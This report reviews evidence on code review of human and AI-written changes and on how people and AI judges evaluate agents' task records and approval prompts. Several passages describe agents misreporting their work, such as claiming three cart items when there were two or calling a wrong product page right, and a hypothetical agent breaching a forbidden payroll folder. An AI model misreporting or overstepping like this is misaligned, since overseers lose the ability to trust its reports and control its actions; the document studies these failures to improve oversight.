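Many software teams use code review, in which someone other than the author reads each change to the code before the team adopts it. Public records of code review contain hundreds of thousands of judgments, far more than exist for research reports or book summaries.

A program is a collection of text files, and a change adds or deletes lines in them. On GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, the author submits the change as a "pull request". Reviewers see the added and deleted lines, file by file, and can comment on any of them or ask for corrections. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, then merge the change into the program or reject it. Many projects also use automatic tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones.

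The size of a change is the number of lines or files it affects, and the review rate is the number of lines a reviewer reads per hour. At 200 lines an hour, a 400-line change takes two hours and a 2,000-line change takes ten, so reviewers of large changes are tempted to read faster. It can then be hard to tell whether they miss defects because the change is large or because they hurry.

Most studies record only what reviewers did, such as how many comments they wrote or whether they accepted the change. Fewer comments may mean that reviewers missed defects or that there were fewer to find. To measure missed defects, researchers need to know about defects the reviewers didn't report, either because the researchers planted them or because they were found later.

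### How fast to read

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs written by developers using the Personal Software Process, in which developers review their own code and log the defects they find then and later. Review rate significantly affected the share of defects that reviews removed, even after accounting for developers' ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code. These results are evidence of how review rate affects missed defects, although people checking their own work may miss different things from an outside reviewer.

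A more famous guideline is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. It comes from a 2006 study at Cisco, summarised in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear Software published the study and, according to CMCrossroads, made the review tool the developers used. AgileConnection's summary leaves out the statistical methods and controls.

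The limit is based on defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines, which was lower in larger changes. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Suppose reviewers find 4 defects in a 100-line change and 10 in a 1,000-line change, so the density falls from 40 per thousand lines to 10. The larger change may have contained 40 defects, of which the reviewers missed 30, or it may have contained only the 10 they found because most of its lines just renamed things. The vendor promised that teams following its advice would find 70% to 90% of defects, but density figures can't establish that.

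The study's figures on speed have the same weakness. Conley, a blogger, quotes its finding that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while those who read more than 450 were below average in 87% of cases. Reading too fast may have made reviewers miss defects, but they may also have read faster when they found little wrong.

The size limit could also be a speed limit in disguise. Suppose reviewers spend an hour on every change and find 15 defects in that hour, which is the number to expect according to a review of the vendor's book in Dr. Dobb's. They would then find 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change and 15 in a 1,000-line change. Giving the larger change five hours might remove the difference, if the reviewers took breaks. (The same review reports that they became much less effective after about an hour.)

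Most defects found in code review make the code harder to understand or modify without affecting what the program visibly does. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews, and about 75% were of this kind.

### Files at the end of the list

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, which has little to do with their importance. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that files shown later received fewer comments. The pattern remained after they accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests. These figures describe reviewers' behavior and don't show that later files contained more missed defects.

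Fregnan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with planted defects. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change as they normally would, without telling them it contained two defects. The change had five files and fewer than 300 lines. One defect denied some customers a 10% discount they should have received, and the other overcharged for shipping to the UK. For some participants, the file with the discount defect came first and the one with the shipping defect last. For the others, the researchers swapped the two files.

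| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
| Wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

Position clearly mattered for the discount defect, but the difference for the shipping defect could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so they may have missed the discount defect because they spent less time on its file. Most didn't think position had affected their results.

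The change was within the limit of 200 to 400 lines, yet 30 of the 106 participants found neither defect, so a small change doesn't guarantee a good review. The experiment also can't show how many defects people would miss in the last of a hundred files, because every participant reviewed the same five files.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for signs of missed defects in 330,343 real pull requests. Of the files shown first, 56.7% were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those shown thirtieth. This is weak evidence of missed defects, because a rate above 50% suggests that many of the fixes had nothing to do with the change under review, and because only large changes have a thirtieth file.

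Their figures on comments are clearer, but describe only reviewers' behaviour. Each additional file in a change reduced by about 8.7% the odds that a given file would receive any comment. At that rate, adding ten files would reduce the odds by 60%.

### Splitting a large change

Suppose an author wants to change 2,000 lines in 40 files. At 200 lines an hour, the review would take ten hours. Splitting the work into ten changes of 200 lines wouldn't reduce the total time, but each review would take only an hour. Each change would also have its own file list, so ten files would appear first in a list instead of one. The maintainers could also reject one change and merge others that didn't depend on it.

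Reviewers often ask for smaller changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2015 study in which the share of useful comments fell as changes touched more files.

The objection to reviewing a large change in pieces is that some faults appear only when a reviewer sees the pieces together. For example, one piece might change a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars, while another multiplies the function's result by 100 to convert it to cents. Each piece looks correct to someone who doesn't know about the other, but customers would pay 100 times the correct price.

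Someone who reads all 2,000 lines could still miss this. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's working memory was related to how well they found defects spread over several places, but only weakly to how well they found others. A team could split the change, run the tests on all the pieces combined, and ask one person to review only how the pieces connect.

Reviewers sometimes need code that isn't in the change, even when nobody has split the change up. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on changes written by AI agents and found that 6.5% named something elsewhere in the project. In one case, an agent had updated documentation, and the reviewer recommended highlighting a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's software misses many such references.

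Very small changes may also give reviewers too little context. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, files were least likely to need a later bug fix when the change included around ten files, and more likely to need one when the change was very small or very large. But people may make very small changes mostly to code that already has problems, so this result isn't a good reason to combine small changes into larger ones.

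### Changes written by AI

Most AI-written changes in public projects have not been especially large. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 567 human-written ones by the same developers in the same projects. The AI-written changes added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the human-written ones. They were also more likely to mix several purposes, such as fixing a bug and adding tests (40% compared with 12%), which may make them harder to review than their size suggests.

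Later studies differ on the size of AI-written changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports a negligible difference in the number of changed lines. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, cite some studies that found AI-written changes larger and others that found them smaller.

Maintainers accepted AI-written changes less often in two comparisons. The second, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), covers changes meant to improve a program's performance.

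| Comparison | Merged, AI | Merged, human | Median time to merge, AI | Median time to merge, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 83.8% | 91.0% | 74 minutes | 62 minutes |
| *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* | 57% | 65% | 2 minutes | 159 minutes |

Time to merge can overstate time spent reviewing, because a change can wait overnight before anyone opens it. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would get through about seven lines in two minutes, so many of the changes merged that quickly probably had no real review.

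Maintainers are somewhat less likely to merge larger AI-written changes. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 AI-written changes, of which maintainers merged 71%. If you picked one merged and one unmerged change at random, the unmerged one would have more changed lines roughly 58% of the time. This doesn't show that the larger changes had more defects, since 38% of the 600 rejected changes that the researchers sampled had received no meaningful human review. One maintainer rejected a change with the comment "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

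It is also unclear how much human attention AI-written changes get. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, similar to the share for human-written changes. But for 40% of AI-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who told the agent to write the code. AI-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether that developer counts as independent.

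Comment counts don't settle the question either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that software agents were the only reviewers for 58% of the AI-written changes with any recorded review. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. The extra rounds may mean that people found more problems, or that the agents needed more attempts to fix them.

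*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, tried to measure the defects that reviewers miss. After accounting for the size of the change, the researchers found that developers made a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But developers also added a new feature 4.8 points more often. They seem to have been busier in general, so the study found no clear sign that reviewers missed more defects in AI-written changes. The researchers couldn't see which files each change affected, so they couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the earlier change.

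The amount of code that one person can produce is growing. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to estimates by three AI models. If reviewing such work takes a quarter of the time needed to write it by hand, one person's output from one of those days needs more than six hours of review.

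### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Automatic tests can run on a change of any size, which can save reviewers time, but they can only detect the faults that someone wrote a test for.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 programming tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then examined 15 of the agent's changes, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one failed at the task itself. METR estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes each on average.

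The staff weren't maintainers of those projects, and they knew that an AI system had written the code. METR (2026) corrected both problems by having four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that 68% as the best achievable score, so an AI system that had 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

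Maintainers rejected some changes for failing at the task or breaking other code, but others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so it doesn't follow that half of the changes had defects that the tests missed. The 68% also shows how much acceptance depends on the reviewer, since a maintainer had already accepted all of these human-written changes. The AI systems had only one attempt, whereas a human author can usually respond to a reviewer's objections.

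The two METR studies can't show whether tests are a worse guide for large changes than for small ones. The human solutions averaged over 500 lines in the 2025 study and about 17 in the 2026 one, but the studies also used different reviewers, tasks and AI systems. The 2026 study does show that maintainers can reject a change that passes the tests, even when it is short enough to read in a few minutes.

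Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one particular solution, so they may reject an equally valid one. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

Newer AI systems have replaced the ones METR tested. FrontierCode, a benchmark published in June 2026, uses criteria written by more than 20 maintainers to decide whether a change is fit to merge. According to the company blog Hyrax (2026), the best system at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest group of tasks. That result is weak evidence about ordinary changes, but it suggests that the gap between working and acceptable code hadn't closed by then. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on the criteria for each task, which is practical for a benchmark that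 many developers will reuse but not for a change that a team will review once.

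## Judging the steps or the result: records of work by AI agents

An AI agent leaves a record of its work on a task, so evaluators can judge its steps as well as the result. By contrast, a code reviewer usually sees the finished change but not how its author arrived at it.

Suppose a charity asks an agent how much each department spent on travel last year, and tells it to stay out of the payroll folder. The task record might look like this:

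1. The agent lists the files in the finance folder.
2. It opens the travel policy, which contains no figures.
3. It opens the travel spreadsheet and takes the "approved" column for the amounts spent. The real amounts are in the "paid" column.
4. It adds up the amounts for each department.
5. It notices that one department appears under two spellings and merges them.
6. It recalculates the totals.
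7. It compares the totals with the year before and finds a rise of 22%.
8. It draws a chart.
9. It checks that the department totals add up to the overall total, which they do.
10. It delivers a tidy one-page summary, with a note that it has checked the totals.

In an outcome judgment, the evaluator decides whether the result is good. Here the agent's total is wrong, and anyone who knows the true total can reject it in seconds without opening the record. In a process judgment, the evaluator checks whether each step was sound. This takes longer, but it shows where the agent went wrong and can reveal the mistake to someone who doesn't know the true total.

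### When the two judgments differ

If every trip had cost exactly the approved amount, the wrong column would have given the right totals, and someone judging only the result would have missed the mistake. The agent could also have found the right totals in the payroll folder, which the charity had told it not to open. In a real case from *Annotrace* (2026), a team of agents answered a question correctly, but the record shows eight wasted rounds of searching and a check that an agent's reasoning contradicted.

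A sound process can also produce a bad result, for example if the finance office left an outdated spreadsheet in the folder without labeling it as outdated. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of agents that operate computers, excludes runs spoiled by network failures or website blocks, so that a failure reflects the agent's work. This is fair to the agent, but a developer who counts only the remaining runs will overestimate how often users get what they asked for.

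In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 records of agents using websites and answered three separate questions about each: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating the same actions. An agent that bought several products along with the requested one would be judged to have achieved the goal but also to have taken unnecessary actions.

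Outcomes aren't always easy to judge either. Lù's tasks came with automatic rules for deciding success, but these rules passed only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One rule accepted the answer "Acadia National Park" but rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer.

### Why steps are harder to judge than claims

Raters can often check a claim against its source without reading the claims before it, but a step usually makes sense only in light of earlier steps. Adding up a column in step 4 is reasonable in itself, but here it's the wrong column. A rater who asks whether each step follows sensibly from the one before will mark only step 3 wrong and score the process 90%. A rater who marks every step that uses a wrong figure will mark seven steps wrong and score it 30%. Errors often spread this way in teams of agents. *AgentAsk* (2025), an audit of 824 logs, identifies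 single errors that spread from message to message as a fundamental cause of failure.

Harmless detours can look like errors. Step 2 was useless, but the agent couldn't know that before it opened the file. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) therefore doesn't count failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes the agent recovers from as errors in themselves. Annotators have to read on to apply this rule, because they can't tell at step 3 whether the agent will notice its mistake at step 6.

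Small errors are also very common. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) found errors in 144 of 148 records of agents that answered research questions or fixed software, so anyone who required a flawless process would reject nearly every run. Of the 841 errors, 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow an instruction. Annotators also rated each error's impact as low, medium or high.

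Judging work step by step has a longer history in mathematics. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model on people's labels for individual steps in a language model's solutions. A reader can judge a step in a mathematical solution from the problem and the lines above it, but an agent's step may also depend on files and websites that the record doesn't reproduce.

### The decisive error

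A failed run may contain several mistakes, and developers mostly want to know which one made it fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call this the decisive error in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. A mistake is decisive if the failed run would succeed once that mistake is replaced with a correct action, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps adjusted so that they are correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In the charity's record, the decisive error is at step 3.

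Suppose the agent also makes an unrelated mistake at step 7, comparing the totals with the wrong year. Step 3 is still the decisive error, because correcting it makes all the later steps correct, including step 7, while correcting only step 7 leaves the wrong column in place. But if a developer fixed only the decisive error, the next summary would still compare the wrong years.

Under a stricter definition, correcting step 3 would change only the later steps that depended on it. The mistake at step 7 would remain, so correcting either mistake alone would not save the task, and the run would have no decisive error.

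Under the formula, a harmless slip can also count as the decisive error. Suppose the agent misread the date on the travel policy at step 2 but never used the date. Correcting step 2 makes every later step correct, so the task succeeds and step 2 becomes the earliest decisive error. Zhang's annotators probably avoided such verdicts because they had to pick out the most severe mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues concede that severity can be subjective.

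Researchers can test whether a step caused a failure by correcting it and letting the agent continue from there. *MASIF* (2026) describes a system called DoVer that does this. An agent may act differently on each run, so one success after a correction could be luck. A fair test would need several reruns with the correction and several without it.

Experts can also disagree about what the agent should have done. One reader of the charity's record might blame step 3, while another blames step 9, where a check against bank statements would have caught the mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as reasonable. It keeps all three experts' answers and reasons, and identifies the steps that all three blamed.

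### How long annotation takes and how well people agree

Three experts labelled 184 failed runs for Zhang and colleagues. Runs by automatically assembled teams of agents had at most 10 steps, while those by a hand-built system had between 5 and 130. The experts spent 84 hours on the work, about 27 minutes per run. They had to visit websites themselves to learn whether a site lacked a fact or the agent had overlooked it. The researchers left out many of the hand-built system's runs because the logs were so complex to annotate. Including them would probably have raised the average time per run.

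The three experts each labelled a third of the runs alone, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the answers. They then discussed the doubtful cases until everyone was persuaded, instead of taking a majority vote, and checked one another's labels. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but it can also lead people to defer to whoever is most confident, and the final labels don't show which happened.

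Deshpande and colleagues had annotators mark every error they could find in records of AI agents' work. The records averaged about 8 logged operations for research questions and 33 for programming tasks, but even the research records averaged 287,000 tokens in raw form. The first annotation took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking brought the total to almost two hours per record. Even so, annotators didn't verify facts against anything outside the record.

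Reviewers checked 63 of these records and changed the labels on 5% to 6% of the operations. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement. But the figure doesn't measure how often two people working separately would mark the same errors. Reviewers may simply accept existing labels, and only 29% of all operations contained an error.

MAST is a widely used taxonomy of 14 ways that teams of agents fail, including unclear specifications, poor coordination and inadequate checking. *MASIF* reports that MAST's developers analysed 1,642 records. For an earlier version, six experts worked through 200 records that averaged over 15,000 lines each. At ten words a line and 250 words a minute, reading one would take ten hours, so the experts may well have skimmed. Three of them labelled 15 records independently, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

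*Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four categories. Three annotators independently chose the main category for each failed run and the earliest step at which a correction could help. The table compares agreement on different questions.

| Question | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent succeed? | Lù and colleagues | 89.3% |
| Which kinds of failure occurred? | MAST | kappa 0.88 |
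| What kind of error is in each message? | *AgentAsk* | kappa 0.84 |
| What was the main kind of failure? | *Repair or Resample?* | kappa 0.62 |
| What was the earliest step worth correcting? | *Repair or Resample?* | 73.9% among all three annotators |

Any two of the three annotators chose the same earliest step about 81% of the time, an estimate based on how often all three or only two agreed. That is good agreement for such a fine-grained question. The *AgentAsk* figure may overstate agreement, because its annotators cross-checked their work and settled disputes over several rounds. Lù's figure comes from one agent's runs on one set of tasks. If each expert passed 42% of those runs, the share that the published labels count as successful, kappa was about 0.78. Lù and colleagues settled disputes by discussion. They report agreement only on success, so it's unclear how well experts agree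 about side effects.

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the decisive error. With the best methods, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the exact step fell to nearly zero for the longest logs. All three methods still identified the agent responsible for the most failures in the hand-built system, so a model that is often wrong about single runs can help a developer decide which agent to check first. Newer models may do much better on single runs.

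### Approving steps as they happen

Some agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, so the user judges each step before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of such requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Anthropic says that most requests are probably safe and routine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A perfect user would refuse those 30 and approve the other 97%. A user who refused 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only about one harmful request.

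The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse, but plans may need changes more often than commands do. The 97% also excludes requests that users never saw. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically.

Anthropic tested whether people notice harmful requests by having 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

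This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, and vigilance research would predict the drop. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and was about to make this check the default. It didn't report in its post how often people or the check refused safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

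Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the harm, and users might have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the gap may not be due to the check.

New sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automatic check by default since August 2026. The company still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. This review is more likely to work if the agent doesn't also ask about dozens of trivial steps.

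### Aids for reading a record

People who read a record afterwards can take their time, but few read all of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb. (Unless they choose steps at random, such checks can't show how common errors are.)

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 technology workers. In the first, participants had the agent's usual record of steps, screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

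The record can be wrong. One participant read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. AI judges make the same mistake. In a case from Lù and colleagues, an agent opened the wrong product page but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed.

The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. An outline of the charity's record would also look reasonable, because it would list reading the spreadsheet, adding up the amounts and checking the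 totals.

For the third study, the researchers added a checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Participants had about five minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's published averages.

| | Usual record | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
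| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but none of the gain came from finding more errors. The checklist saved some time and made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. One possible reason is that the researchers wrote the checklists from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have hidden some of the checklist's benefit.

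Other aids have done better on narrower questions. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about ten records from a coding agent. They were faster and more accurate with a visual display than with the agent's ordinary log. But each question told them what to look for, such as the cause of an error.

Aids also tend to leave out what the agent didn't do. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants wanted to know which sources the agent had never opened and what it had looked for but not found. *Atlas* (2026) points out that directions an agent tried and abandoned don't show in its final output, so a reader has to search the log for them. In the charity's case, a summary might reduce step 3 to "read the travel spreadsheet". The reader would have to open the spreadsheet to see that it had a second column of amounts.
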